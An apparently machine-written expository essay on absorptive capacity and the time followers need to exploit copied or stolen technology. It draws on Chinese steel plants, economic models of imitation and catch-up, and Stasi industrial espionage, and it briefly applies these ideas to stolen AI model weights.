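# Absorptive capacity and the time it takes to exploit copied or stolen technology

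## What a follower needs besides the thing it has copied

Absorptive capacity is economists' term for the know-how a firm or country must already have before it can use knowledge from outside. It matters when a follower tries to obtain and use a leader's better technology. Followers have bought licences, hired foreign engineers, taken apart rival products and stolen blueprints, with very uneven results. Historians have studied the question through cases such as the Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber, and economists through the records of firms and factories. The question has arisen again in discussions of security at AI companies, because their most valuable possession is a file that a thief could in principle steal over a network.

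Chinese steelmaking in the 1950s shows the puzzle unusually clearly. The Soviet Union had agreed to help China build heavy industry by duplicating whole Soviet factories. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one meant for Taiyuan, which kept using old Chinese equipment. The Soviet instructors reached China only in 1958, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They had trained the workers at Baotou but not yet those at Tangshan when the two governments fell out and the Soviet Union recalled its experts.

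Baotou and Tangshan had the same kind of furnace. Clark, who had long studied Soviet and Chinese industry, visited both plants in the early 1960s. He found systematic quality control and high-quality steel at Baotou. Tangshan's equipment was just as modern, but he found workers there "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking". Many of the products had flaws, and the plant scrapped a very large share of its output.

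Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, tell this story and then test whether it holds for all 304 steel plants in the programme. When the Soviets left, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. Fires, late deliveries and late translators did much to determine what each plant received, and before the transfers the three groups had similar output, productivity and workforces. Machines alone made no significant difference for the first two years. By the seventh year, machine-only plants produced 12.0% more steel than plants with neither, but this advantage then shrank and was no longer significant after 20 years. Training made a difference sooner. Plants with both produced 7.9% more than machine-only plants after two years, 19.1% more within 20 years and 48.7% more after 40.

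The numbers come from a command economy in which managers had reasons to exaggerate their results. Giorcelli and Li reply that they used internal reports, which industry peers checked, and that tonnages are hard to fake when another state firm takes delivery of the steel. That seems a fair answer, though they concede that they can't rule out manipulation. The more important caveat for theft is that the Soviet Union gave all this willingly. Even the machine-only plants received complete, working, state-of-the-art equipment, and a thief with only drawings would start further behind.

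### Absorptive capacity, tacit knowledge and complementary inputs

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to "recognize the value of new, external information", to "assimilate it", and to "apply it to commercial ends". A ministry or an army has different ends, but the rest of the definition still applies. Each of these abilities can fail separately. A firm may overlook a valuable discovery, see its value without understanding it, or understand it without knowing how to turn it into a product.

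They argue that this ability depends mostly on related knowledge the firm already has, ranging from basic skills and a shared language to acquaintance with the latest science in the field. One experiment they cite compared students who learned the programming language LISP from scratch with students who already knew another language, Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, in part because they already understood various programming concepts. Firms gain such knowledge as a by-product of doing their own research or running their own production lines, and they can also pay for training. Buying it ready-made works less well, because new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. Much of what they need to know is specific to the firm.

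Tacit knowledge is skill that its holders cannot fully write down. Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, contrasts it with codified knowledge, which can be put into documents. Codified knowledge is easier to send and receive, which also makes it easier to steal. Tacit knowledge is hard to pass on unless someone who has it can demonstrate it, so spies will tend to obtain much more codified knowledge than tacit knowledge.

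Complementary inputs are the other things needed to make or use a copied design: materials, components, machines, computing power and organisation. Teece uses a narrower, commercial version of the idea, "complementary assets" such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support, to explain why inventors so often lose to imitators. The British firm EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973. It lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth year, while later entrants went on profiting. Followers sometimes have complementary inputs that the leader lacks. How hard these inputs are to get depends on how specialised they are. A running-shoe factory can use mostly general equipment, which is for sale, but Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops set up specially for it.

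A croissant recipe illustrates the difference between complementary inputs, tacit knowledge and absorptive capacity. Suppose a rival photographs a famous bakery's recipe card. The butter, flour, cold room and oven are complementary inputs, which the rival can buy. The famous baker can also tell by touch when the butter is ready to fold without cracking, and this is tacit knowledge that the card doesn't record. Absorptive capacity is the rival's own ability to understand and use what he has copied. A rival who has made puff pastry for ten years can read the card's shorthand, see which step matters, notice that his own flour takes up more water, and probably work out how to judge the butter after a few spoiled batches. A rival who has only fried doughnuts may never learn to make the croissants from the same card.

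The three can be separated in much the same way in the steel plants. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the groups in the number of workers or the amounts of coke and iron, so those complementary inputs were roughly equal. Machine-only plants also had about as much capital as the trained plants for the first ten years. The difference between Baotou and Tangshan was know-how, some of which the instructors taught in lectures and some of which they could presumably show at the furnace.

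### What a follower can take

Engineers can measure every part of a finished object, such as an aircraft or a machine tool, and know that its design works, but they may learn very little about how it was made. Teece's example is the catalyst in a petrochemical plant. Its most important properties depend on its physical structure, but a chemist who analyses that structure still cannot deduce the process that creates it. A licensee who breaks the contract can therefore lose its supply of catalyst and may have to close the plant.

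Drawings and manuals describe only the part of a process that someone wrote down. They help only people who can read them, which has been an obstacle for whole countries. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, studied which countries took up the technologies of the first Industrial Revolution in the late nineteenth century. They found that comparative advantage shifted towards the industries that could benefit from those technologies only in places with access to written technical knowledge. In Japan, they report, this shift appeared only after the government had put vast amounts of such knowledge into writing. Readers with some grounding can therefore learn a great deal from documents in their own language.

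Software is unusual among the older kinds of stolen technology because a copy is perfect and costs almost nothing. The copy works as well as the original from the first day if the follower has a machine that can run it. But a follower who has only the executable, and not the source code, can use the program long before he can improve it.

A skilled person transfers tacit knowledge better than anything else on the list. *Technology Transfer and Agricultural Development*, by the agricultural economists Ruttan and Hayami (1971), observes that the craft of science spreads largely through long personal contact and counts the migration of scientists as an important part of successful transfers. But each person knows only part of the work. The Soviet instructors in China had just learned to operate specific machines, and their translators knew the vocabulary of specific projects, so they were very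 hard to reassign.

For similar reasons, a task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), which advises the Pentagon, ranked control of design and manufacturing know-how first among the ways to keep America's technological lead in its report on technology exports. This was the judgement of a panel from industry and government, and the steel plants are better evidence for the same view.

The newest item is a set of AI model weights. A model of the kind behind a chatbot turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers stored in a file, called weights, and produces an answer. The developer usually starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on an enormous quantity of examples and practice tasks. This process is called training, and running the finished model is called inference. Both require compute, meaning specialised chips and the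 calculations they perform. Training an advanced model can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A single answer takes far less compute, but the demand for inference grows with every user and every task.

Stolen weights, like stolen software, are perfect copies but can't be used without hardware. They are also a little like the catalyst, because they result from a process but contain little information about it.

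### Capability gap and calendar lag

A follower can be "behind" in two senses, and theft affects each differently. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology performs than the follower's at a given time. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader's technology performed as well as the follower's does now. If L(t) is the leader's performance in year t and F(t) is the follower's, the gap is L(t) − F(t), and the lag is the number of years ℓ for which L(t − ℓ) = F(t).

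In an invented example, the leader's engines have a thrust of 100 units and gain 5 units a year, while the follower's engines have a thrust of 80. The gap is 20 units and the lag is four years. If the leader had been gaining 10 units a year, the same four-year lag would mean a gap of 40 units. If both sides stop improving, the gap stays at 20 units while the lag grows by a year every year. The gap can't be calculated from the lag, or the lag from the gap, without also knowing how fast the leader is improving.

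Suppose the follower steals the drawings of the leader's current engine and takes three years, the exploitation time, to produce it in quantity. By then the follower's engines have reached 100 and the leader's 115, a gap of 15 and a lag of three years. Without the theft, a follower improving at the leader's pace would have reached 95, still four years behind, so a perfect copy has gained it one year. The copy brings the follower level only if the leader stops improving; otherwise, the lag when the copy comes into use equals the exploitation time plus the age of the version stolen.

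A claim about how far a follower lags also needs to specify which performance it compares. Giorcelli and Li cite an estimate that China's industrial technology went from a century behind the developed nations in 1949 to a comparable level in ten years. This estimate measures calendar lag, and it may well be right about the machinery. But Tangshan had that machinery and still had heaps of scrap, so the estimate doesn't show how well the machinery was used.

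### Three stages after acquisition

The time after a follower obtains a technology divides into three stages. The first ends when the follower has one working copy. The second, and with it the exploitation time, ends with use in quantity, when the follower can make or run as many copies as it needs at tolerable cost and quality. In the third, the follower improves the technology independently of the leader.

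In statistics, the presence of a technology in a country is easy to confuse with how intensively people there use it. The survey *Technology Diffusion* (2022) points out that a measure of presence does not capture intensity of use. By such a measure, a country with one computer and a country with a million both count as having computers.

Ruttan and Hayami drew similar distinctions for farming. A country first imports the materials themselves, then copies designs, and finally learns to create designs that suit its own conditions. The Soviet Union went through the first two phases quickly with tractors. It had about 1,000 tractors in 1924 and more than 200,000 in 1934, roughly half of them imported. Domestic production rose from 17 tractors in 1924 to about 100,000 in 1934. The early models were direct copies of American machines, mainly Fordsons and International Harvesters, built in factories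 that American firms had designed and American foremen had helped to run.

Ruttan and Hayami write that the third phase was "aborted" in the Soviet Union, where industry went on building large tractors although smaller ones would have made better use of the country's land and labour. In Japan, hand tractors were almost unknown in the 1940s, but farms had 2.5 million of them by 1965. The first Japanese models were too heavy for their power and badly suited to paddy fields. The makers soon fixed this, because they had engineers to spare after the end of the war cut off the machinery industry's military orders. But Stalin's government wanted big tractors in order to push peasants into collective farms. A follower can stop short of the third phase because it lacks the skill or because its rulers do not want what the skill would produce, and an observer cannot tell which from output figures alone.

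A claim that theft "closed the gap" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the stage. After seven years, transferring equipment seemed to have worked for the machine-only steel plants. After 20 years their advantage had gone, and the trained plants were the ones developing new steelmaking processes and replacing their Soviet machines with better ones, at a time when China had very little contact with foreign industry. The stage that matters also depends on what the follower wants. A government seeking nuclear weapons as a deterrent may be content with a handful that work, whereas a steel industry or a bomber force is of little use until it is large.

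For a stolen AI model, the first stage ends when the thief has loaded the weights onto suitable chips and is getting answers as good as the owner's. The second ends when the thief can run enough copies, for enough users or tasks, to matter commercially or militarily. Reaching the third means training a better successor.

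## The economic theory of absorptive capacity

Economists long worried more about inventors than about imitators. They treated technical knowledge as a public good, which, like street lighting, many people can use at once and few can be kept from using. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, trace this view to work by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Arrow argued that no law could give a discoverer full ownership of information, because any productive use of it reveals at least part of it. A firm that does research therefore bears the whole cost while its rivals share the benefit, so it does too little research. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, mention tax credits for research and development (R&D) as a remedy based on this reasoning.

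In this account, imitators received knowledge free of charge. Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don’t Rush*, notes that most later models of competing firms kept this assumption and treated a rival's discoveries as "manna from heaven", a phrase he takes from the economists Kamien and Zang. If that were right, a stolen blueprint would be worth as much to a beginner as to an expert.

Cohen and Levinthal accepted that knowledge leaks, but denied that it is free to absorb. In their 1989 article *Innovation and Learning*, which preceded their better-known 1990 paper, they argued that R&D both produces new discoveries and makes a firm better at understanding and using other people's.

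### The model of 1989

They put the argument into an equation for the technical knowledge, z, that a firm gains in a given period:

z = M + g × (θ × R + T)

M is the firm's own R&D and R is its rivals' combined R&D. The share of the rivals' knowledge that spills over is θ (theta), which ranges from 0, when patents or secrecy prevent any spillover, to 1, when all of the knowledge spills over. T is knowledge from outside the industry, for instance from universities and government laboratories. The bracket therefore contains everything the firm could in principle learn from others. The fraction it can absorb, g, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with M.

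A firm's own R&D therefore both produces discoveries and lets the firm absorb outside knowledge. Because g multiplies the bracketed terms, a firm with no absorptive capacity gains nothing from outside knowledge, however much is available.

Suppose two firms learn nothing from each other and face the same rivals, who do 100 units of R&D. Half of that spills over and universities add 30 units, so each firm can absorb up to 80 units of outside knowledge. Firm A does 30 units of R&D and firm B does 10. The equation doesn't specify the exact form of g, so this example uses a formula from a similar model by Grünfeld, g = aM/(1 + aM), where a larger a means that learning is easier. If a is 0.1, firm A absorbs 75% of the outside knowledge and firm B absorbs 50%.

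Firm A ends up with 30 + 60 = 90 units and firm B with 10 + 40 = 50. A did only 20 more units of research than B but finishes 40 units ahead, because it also absorbed 20 more units of other people's research. On the older view, g would be 1 for every firm, and the totals would be 110 and 90. A third firm that did no research would have 80 units on the older view and none on Cohen and Levinthal's.

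This model can represent a theft as a rise in θ. If spies bring both firms everything their rivals know, θ rises from 0.5 to 1 and outside knowledge grows from 80 to 130 units. Firm A gains 37.5 units and firm B gains 25. The firm that does no research still gains nothing, although it had the most to learn.

Leahy and Neary find one feature of the model unsatisfactory: the fraction of available knowledge a firm absorbs depends only on its own R&D, not on how much there is to absorb. Firm B would absorb half of one stolen manual and also half of a warehouse full of manuals. A real research staff presumably could not absorb nearly that much, so the model probably exaggerates what a weak follower gets from a very large theft.

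### Harder knowledge

Cohen and Levinthal list several reasons why some knowledge takes more preparation to absorb. It may be complex, remote from the firm's own problems, or less fully written down. In a field where each finding builds on earlier ones, a newcomer has to learn those first. In a fast-moving field, a firm needs a larger staff just to keep up.

In the example, harder knowledge means a smaller a. If a falls from 0.1 to one thirtieth, firm A absorbs 50% of the outside knowledge and firm B only 25%. Both absorb less than before, but A now absorbs twice as much as B instead of one and a half times as much.

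Cohen and Levinthal also assume that the harder the knowledge, the more each extra unit of R&D adds to absorptive capacity. This is plausible for easy knowledge, since a firm needs no research of its own to learn something that anyone can understand. Leahy and Neary object that it can't hold at every level of difficulty, because research is also useless for absorbing knowledge that nobody could absorb. Grünfeld's formula is consistent with their objection. If each firm adds 10 units of R&D, firm A absorbs 4 more units from outside when the knowledge is easier and nearly 6 more when it is harder. Firm B absorbs about 13 more units when the knowledge is easier but only 12 more when it is harder. Difficulty can therefore make further R&D more worthwhile for a follower that is already well prepared and less worthwhile for a beginner.

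In Cohen and Levinthal's model, leaks can increase research, whereas economists had thought that leaks discourage it because rivals share the results. If a firm must do research to use what leaks from others, leaks also give it a reason to do more, and this effect can outweigh the first when learning is difficult. Grünfeld disputes how often it does, because a firm that knows its rivals will learn from its research has a reason to cut back, which leaves less for everyone to learn. In his model of two competing firms, absorptive capacity raises R&D only if the market is small or the learning effect is weak. Both models assume that a firm without R&D learns little, and this is the assumption that matters to a follower.

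### What the survey data showed

To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal needed to know how difficult the relevant knowledge was in each industry, which nobody had measured directly. They used a survey by Richard Levin and colleagues that asked managers of American R&D laboratories to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant eleven fields of science were to technical progress in their line of business. The managers also rated outside sources of knowledge such as universities and suppliers. Cohen and Levinthal combined the answers with Federal Trade Commission records of R&D spending from 1975 to 1977, covering 1,719 business units in 318 firms.

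They reasoned that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science, because basic scientists don't aim their work at the firm's problems. They therefore expected firms to spend more on R&D where basic science matters more, so that they could absorb it. Their data supported this. In one of their three statistical methods, R&D spending was higher by about 0.19% of sales for each extra point of relevance for a basic field, and lower by about 0.08% of sales for each extra point for an applied field. The difference between the two was significant under all three methods.

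The sources of knowledge showed a similar pattern. The importance of university research was associated with the most R&D, followed by that of government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, whose knowledge is the most ready to use. Not all the differences in this ranking were statistically significant. Computer science was an exception to the pattern among fields, because it is applied but was associated with about as much R&D as some of the basic ones. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that its rapid progress made it hard to follow, which may be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. In chemicals and electrical equipment, they found signs that R&D rose with spillovers, although these estimates weren't quite significant under one of the methods.

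This is good evidence that firms spend as though they needed research to learn, but weaker evidence that they do learn more, because the data don't measure learning. Firms in industries close to basic science may also spend more on research just because it leads to better products there.

Later tests looked at returns as well as spending. Researchers typically multiplied a firm's R&D by its rivals' R&D and found that the product helped to predict returns, as absorptive capacity would imply. *R&D/Returns Causality* points out that it is hard to see what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%. One possible explanation for the finding is that high spending and high returns both come from something innate to the firm, in which case spending more would not help a weaker firm catch up.

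### People and organisations

The equation treats a firm as a single learner, while Cohen and Levinthal's 1990 paper considers the people inside it. A firm can absorb only what its members can understand, but its capacity is more than the sum of theirs. It also depends on employees passing ideas to one another, because the one who comes across a useful idea is often far from the one who could apply it.

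Many firms rely on "gatekeepers", employees who follow outside developments and translate them for their colleagues. This works only if the colleagues have enough background to understand the translation. It works badly when a field is changing fast and nobody can predict which department will need a new piece of information. In that case, Cohen and Levinthal recommend that a firm put a wide range of its employees in contact with the outside world.

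A common language within the firm helps too, up to a point. People with the same training and habits explain things to each other quickly, but they may fail to understand an outsider's idea or dismiss it because they didn't think of it. Cohen and Levinthal cite a study of R&D teams by Katz and Allen, who found that the longer a team had been together, the less it communicated with outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal approve of the Japanese practice of sending researchers to work in marketing or manufacturing, often for several years. These researchers share enough knowledge with their colleagues there to talk to them, and still know things they don't. Cohen and Levinthal expect more trouble where a design department just hands its drawings to the next department.

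An intelligence service that steals drawings for a factory is in much the same position as a gatekeeper, but it usually has two extra handicaps. Its officers may not know the technology well enough to see which documents matter, and secrecy may stop them from showing the documents to all the engineers who could judge.

A firm needs preparation to use another's technology even when the other side consents. Cohen and Levinthal note that joint research ventures, whose results all the member firms may use, are more typical of mature technologies than of fast-moving ones. They think the cost of absorbing the results is at least part of the reason, and they warn firms that join a venture in a fast-moving field to budget for their own research as well.

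### Lockout

A firm that learns something this year can learn related things more cheaply next year and better judge which new developments are worth pursuing. What it can absorb now therefore depends on what it chose to study years ago, a pattern economists call path dependence.

Cohen and Levinthal conclude that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never be able to use new knowledge in it again, however valuable that knowledge becomes. They call this lockout and give two reasons for it. First, the firm no longer understands the early signs that the field is becoming important, so it sees no reason to return. Second, even if it does notice, it has missed the knowledge on which the newest work builds, and getting back in costs more than staying in would have.

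A firm's ambitions can have the same effect. Cohen and Levinthal name Hewlett-Packard and Sony as firms that knew enough to see technical opportunities and set their goals accordingly. A firm that knows less may look for something new only when its profits fall. Such a firm does little research, so it keeps missing opportunities, and it may be quite content with its performance.

The examples given for the theory are suggestive at best. When Monsanto stopped making a type of silicon for electronics, Robert Reich feared that it had left for good, since "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on", but this was a prediction about a single company. Some makers of mechanical calculators left the industry when electronic ones arrived, as the theory would predict, but they also had factories and repair staff suited to the wrong product, which could also explain why they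 left.

A locked-out firm stays out because returning would cost more than it expects to earn, but a government that wants a weapon badly enough may accept a cost that no company would. The first of the two reasons for lockout is also weaker when a follower copies a leader, because a government that has watched another country's new bomber fly knows that the design works and has a fair idea of its value. It still has to make up the missing years of engineering. Aghion and Jaravel extend the argument to whole countries, where it helps to explain why some laggards catch up and others fall further behind.

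### Potential and realised capacity

Zahra and George proposed the best-known revision of the theory in 2002. They divided absorptive capacity into potential and realised capacity, each made up of two abilities. Potential capacity is the ability to acquire outside knowledge and to assimilate it, which means analysing and understanding it. Realised capacity is the ability to transform that knowledge, by combining it with what the firm already knows, and to exploit it in products or processes.

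Suppose the staff of a research institute can explain every foreign paper on a new alloy, but the steelworks across the road still uses its old recipe. Together they have plenty of potential capacity and very little realised capacity, so more foreign papers or spies won't help them. A steelworks with excellent production engineers but nobody who reads foreign papers has the opposite problem, and a well-chosen theft might help it a great deal.

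Todorova and Durisin objected in 2007 to where Zahra and George had drawn the line between potential and realised absorptive capacity. They argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not a later step. People assimilate a new idea when it fits what they already think. Transformation is changing how they think when it doesn't fit. An engineer who has always riveted aircraft can assimilate a better rivet, but bonding the panels with glue would require him to rethink how the structure carries its load. If this is right, both processes are ways of understanding something, and it makes little sense to count one as potential and the other as realised. Todorova and Durisin also wanted to restore Cohen and Levinthal's first step, recognising the value of outside knowledge, which Zahra and George had replaced with acquiring it. A thief can acquire a document without seeing why it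 matters, so the older version seems to describe theft better.

The split is still useful for describing a common failure, but it doesn't explain it, since a follower with low realised capacity is by definition one that has understood something and not used it. The cause might be poor management, missing machine tools or a ministry that rewards output of the old product.

### The trouble with measuring it

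Many researchers adopted the idea before they agreed on its meaning. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, counted more than 600 journal papers that used it. They cite Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), who concluded that researchers had "reified" absorptive capacity, meaning that researchers treated it as an established thing and no longer stated their assumptions about it. Two studies that use the term may therefore be about different abilities.

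Lane, Koka and Pathak also criticised the usual practice of measuring absorptive capacity by R&D spending. In the 1989 equation, a firm's R&D produces its own discoveries as well as the ability to absorb other people's, so a firm that spends heavily and does well may owe its success entirely to its own discoveries. R&D budgets also leave out much of what builds absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal mention production experience and training, and Lim (2000), in *Basic Research, Applied Research and Innovation in the Semiconductor and Pharmaceutical Industries*, explored other mechanisms. What the Soviet instructors taught at Baotou would probably not have appeared in any research budget.

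Using R&D spending as a proxy for absorptive capacity can produce strange results. Van den Bosch, van Wijk and Volberda (2003) report a study of computer modem makers in which performance in developing new products improved with R&D spending up to a point and then declined. It seems more likely that some of the heaviest spenders spent badly than that they had become too good at using outside knowledge, which is what the decline would mean if R&D spending measured absorptive capacity.

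Other researchers measured results instead. Volberda and colleagues describe a study of drug companies that measured absorptive capacity by the number of patents, the number of new products and the firm's reputation. Such measures can lead to circular reasoning. If a firm counts as having high absorptive capacity because it brings out many new products, its absorptive capacity can't also explain why it brings out so many. Historians can make the same mistake when they say that one country copied a machine because it had the capacity and another failed because it lacked it, if their only evidence of capacity is how the copying went.

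### What an independent measure would look like

To avoid being circular, a measure of absorptive capacity must be based on something other than success with the technology in question, preferably something from before the follower obtained it. The programming experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite meets this condition. The experimenters knew which students had learned Pascal before any of them started on LISP, so the result could have contradicted the theory. The comparison of Chinese steel plants nearly meets it, because Giorcelli and Li sorted the plants by the training they had received rather than by their later output.

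Among studies of firms, Leahy and Neary single out one by Wakelin as perhaps the most persuasive. She used one set of data to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and a different set to measure the R&D that might spill over to them. The innovators' exports responded more to the spillovers. A record of past innovation is itself a kind of success, so the test is still partly circular, but that success came from other products. Lane, Salk and Lyles measured recognition, assimilation and use separately, and found a difference that a single score would have hidden. Recognition and assimilation affected how much knowledge a firm acquired, while use was associated with better business performance.

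An assessor could ask how many engineers at a government or company about to receive a stolen design had designed something comparable, and how long the same factories had taken to put an earlier foreign product into production. She could also give the engineers a published foreign design with a few deliberate errors added and count how many they found. She could then rank several followers before any of them had built anything. If the ranking were no better than chance, that would count against the theory. Historians can't test dead engineers, but they can look for staff lists, production records and copying projects from before the theft.

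## How quickly followers catch up: models and measurements

Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, argued in a 1952 essay that being far behind can help a country grow. A latecomer can skip the leader's experiments and start with the newest machines, and the longer it has waited, the more there is to borrow. Economists call this the advantages of backwardness. Gerschenkron noted that Germany's blast furnaces became better than England's, and that by the early twentieth century those in southern Russia, which was poorer still, were better equipped than Germany's. He thought borrowing also required capital, which English industry had mostly found on its own but which large investment banks had to supply in Germany and the state had to supply in Russia.

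In 1986 the American economist Moses Abramovitz argued that a backlog of foreign technology gives a country only the potential to grow fast. Whether it grows fast depends on what he called social capability, meaning the technical skills of its people and the quality of its political, commercial and financial institutions. He examined the productivity of sixteen industrial countries from 1870 to 1979. On average the others fell further behind the United States until about 1950 and then caught up quickly. They had a backlog throughout, so the backlog alone can't explain the timing. Abramovitz conceded that nobody knew how to measure social capability, and he used years of schooling as a rough substitute.

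### The Nelson-Phelps model

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, had already put a backlog and the ability to use it into one equation. They began with the observation that better-educated American farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations first. An educated farmer could judge for himself what farm journals and seed companies told him, while a less educated one was prudent to wait until the new technique had worked for his friends. Nelson and Phelps admitted that some of this correlation may be spurious, because progressive and prosperous families also tend to educate their sons.

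Their equation is:

dA/dt = F(h) × (T − A)

A is the level of technology in use, and T is what that level would be if new techniques spread instantly. For a follower country, T can stand for the leader's technology. The left-hand side is the speed at which A improves. F(h) is the catch-up rate, the fraction of the gap between A and T that the follower closes per year, and it rises with education, h. T − A is Gerschenkron's backlog, and F corresponds to social capability, although Nelson and Phelps considered only education. Because the equation multiplies F by the backlog, a follower with no education learns nothing however large the backlog is, much as a firm without research learns nothing in Cohen and Levinthal's model.

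Suppose that T grows at a steady rate r. A follower that starts far behind has a large backlog, so its technology improves faster than the leader's. As it gets closer the backlog shrinks relative to A and its growth slows, until A also grows at the rate r. At that point dA/dt equals rA, so:

rA = F × (T − A), and therefore A/T = F/(F + r)

The follower ends up at a fixed fraction of the frontier. It catches up completely only if r is zero, meaning the leader has stopped improving.

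If the frontier grows at 5% a year and the catch-up rate F is 10%, the follower settles at 10/15, or two thirds, of the frontier. The frontier was at that level about 8 years earlier, which is the calendar lag. If F is 20%, the follower settles at four fifths of the frontier, with a lag of about 4.5 years. Doubling the catch-up rate therefore cuts the lag by nearly half and the gap by two fifths. The table also covers a frontier that grows twice as fast.

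| Growth of the frontier (r) | Catch-up rate (F) | Follower's share of the frontier | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 67% | 8.1 years |
| 5% | 20% | 80% | 4.5 years |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 6.9 years |
| 10% | 20% | 67% | 4.1 years |

When the frontier speeds up, a follower with F at 10% drops from two thirds of the leader's level to half, but its lag gets shorter, so anyone who looked only at the lag would think the follower was doing better.

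Nelson and Phelps also had a simpler model, in which education directly determines the lag. Faster growth at the frontier then widens the gap but leaves the lag unchanged. They preferred the equation above because followers should adopt new techniques sooner when there is more to gain from them, and because extra schooling can't shorten the lag immediately.

Both versions imply that education is worth more when technology advances quickly. In the table, raising F from 10% to 20% improves the follower's long-run technology by 20% if the frontier grows at 5%, and by 33% if it grows at 10%. A gift of technology that leaves F unchanged has only a temporary effect. With r at 5% and F at 10%, the follower loses half of its extra share of the frontier in under five years.

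Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple". The frontier advances at a rate set outside the model, and the follower only borrows technology, so it can never take the lead. The rates in the table are invented. Estimating real ones requires data on what imitation costs, how long it takes and what speeds it up.

### The cost and time of imitation

For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner collected data from firms on the legal imitation of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long (summarised in Mansfield, *R&D and Innovation*, 1984).

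These figures are high because Mansfield and his colleagues counted everything an imitator has to do before it can sell the product. Imitation cost included applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, investment in plant and equipment, and the start of manufacturing and marketing. An imitator can skip much of the research, but it still has to build the factory. The ratio of imitation cost to innovation cost varied considerably between products, and the share of the innovator's costs spent on research explained some of the variation.

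Patents often had only a modest effect on imitation. A patent raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of the 33 products for which the firms gave an estimate, though it at least doubled it for six. Competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

The 70% figure is the ratio of the imitator's development time to the original developer's, counted from when the imitator begins work. If a product took five years to develop and a rival starts on the day it goes on sale, the rival's version will appear three and a half years later. A rival that takes two years to notice the product's value will be five and a half years behind. Secret documents might reduce the time, since the firms in the sample were imitating legally and presumably had to work out for themselves much of what a spy could have brought them. But these were established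 firms in advanced industries, and a less experienced follower could well take longer than the original inventor.

Mansfield's findings offer a comparison with transfers that the owner wants to succeed. American firms often began making a new product abroad within one year of introducing it at home, mostly through their own subsidiaries. They were slower to send manufacturing processes abroad, because they found it harder to tell whether a foreign firm was illegally copying a process than a product.

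### Research and catch-up across industries

Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen tested in 2004 whether research helps followers catch up faster, using data on manufacturing industries in twelve rich countries, mainly from the 1970s and 1980s. They measured technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an industry gets from given amounts of labour and capital. For each industry and year, they identified the country with the highest TFP and measured how far the others were behind it.

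They then explained each industry's productivity growth by its R&D spending, its distance from the leader, and the two multiplied together. The last term tests for absorptive capacity, because research should add more to growth in industries that are further behind if it helps them learn from the leader as well as producing new inventions. They found that it did. Education helped too, while trade had only a small effect. Part of the return to research in a follower country is therefore faster imitation, which studies of the United States alone tend to miss because American industries were so often the leaders.

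This is better evidence than the R&D surveys that Cohen and Levinthal used, because it measures productivity as well as spending. But TFP is a residual, so it includes everything that affects output apart from the quantities of labour and capital, including bad management and errors in the data. If statisticians underestimate an industry's productivity one year, the industry will seem to catch up the next. The twelve countries could also trade, license and hire freely, so the results describe learning in general and can't isolate theft.

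### East German industrial espionage

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates how stolen technology affected productivity in East German industries. After the Second World War, Western governments restricted exports of military technology to the Soviet bloc, and later of much civilian technology. East Germany relied increasingly on the Stasi, its Ministry for State Security, to obtain what it couldn't buy.

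In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson describe how the ministry organised this. By the end of 1988, its section for science and technology had about 260 full-time staff. Three departments, each responsible for particular industries, collected material, and a fourth evaluated it. Most of the informants in the West were salaried men, often mid-level engineers. One was Peter Alwardt, an engineer at AEG-Telefunken code-named Alfred.

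The Stasi kept a database of these deliveries, which survived by luck in the upheaval after the Berlin Wall fell. It records each item's date of receipt, the informant's code name and a list of keywords. Glitz and Meyersson list the most productive informants in their online appendix. Alfred supplied 890 items between 1970 and 1989, and the busiest informant, Froebel, supplied 5,344 in eight years. The top twenty together supplied about 42,500.

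Glitz and Meyersson used the 2,000 most common keywords to assign the items to sixteen industrial sectors. An item labelled with electrochemistry, microelectronics and crystal growing, for example, counted once for chemicals and once for electronics. They left out the 18.6% of items whose keywords didn't indicate a particular sector. According to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), the final estimates use 151,627 items.

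The association also reproduces two charts from the study. One shows East German production of microcomputers alongside the number of stolen items that mentioned microcomputers or the chip makers Intel and Zilog, and the other does the same for polyester fibre and silk. In both, production and espionage moved closely together. This may mean that espionage helped production, but a ministry planning to make more computers would also have asked its spies for more information about them.

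### The comparison across sectors

Glitz and Meyersson tested whether a sector's productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more over three years when the sector had received more stolen information relative to its output. They controlled for lasting differences between sectors, anything that affected all sectors in the same year, the number of patents on each side, and the initial size of the gap.

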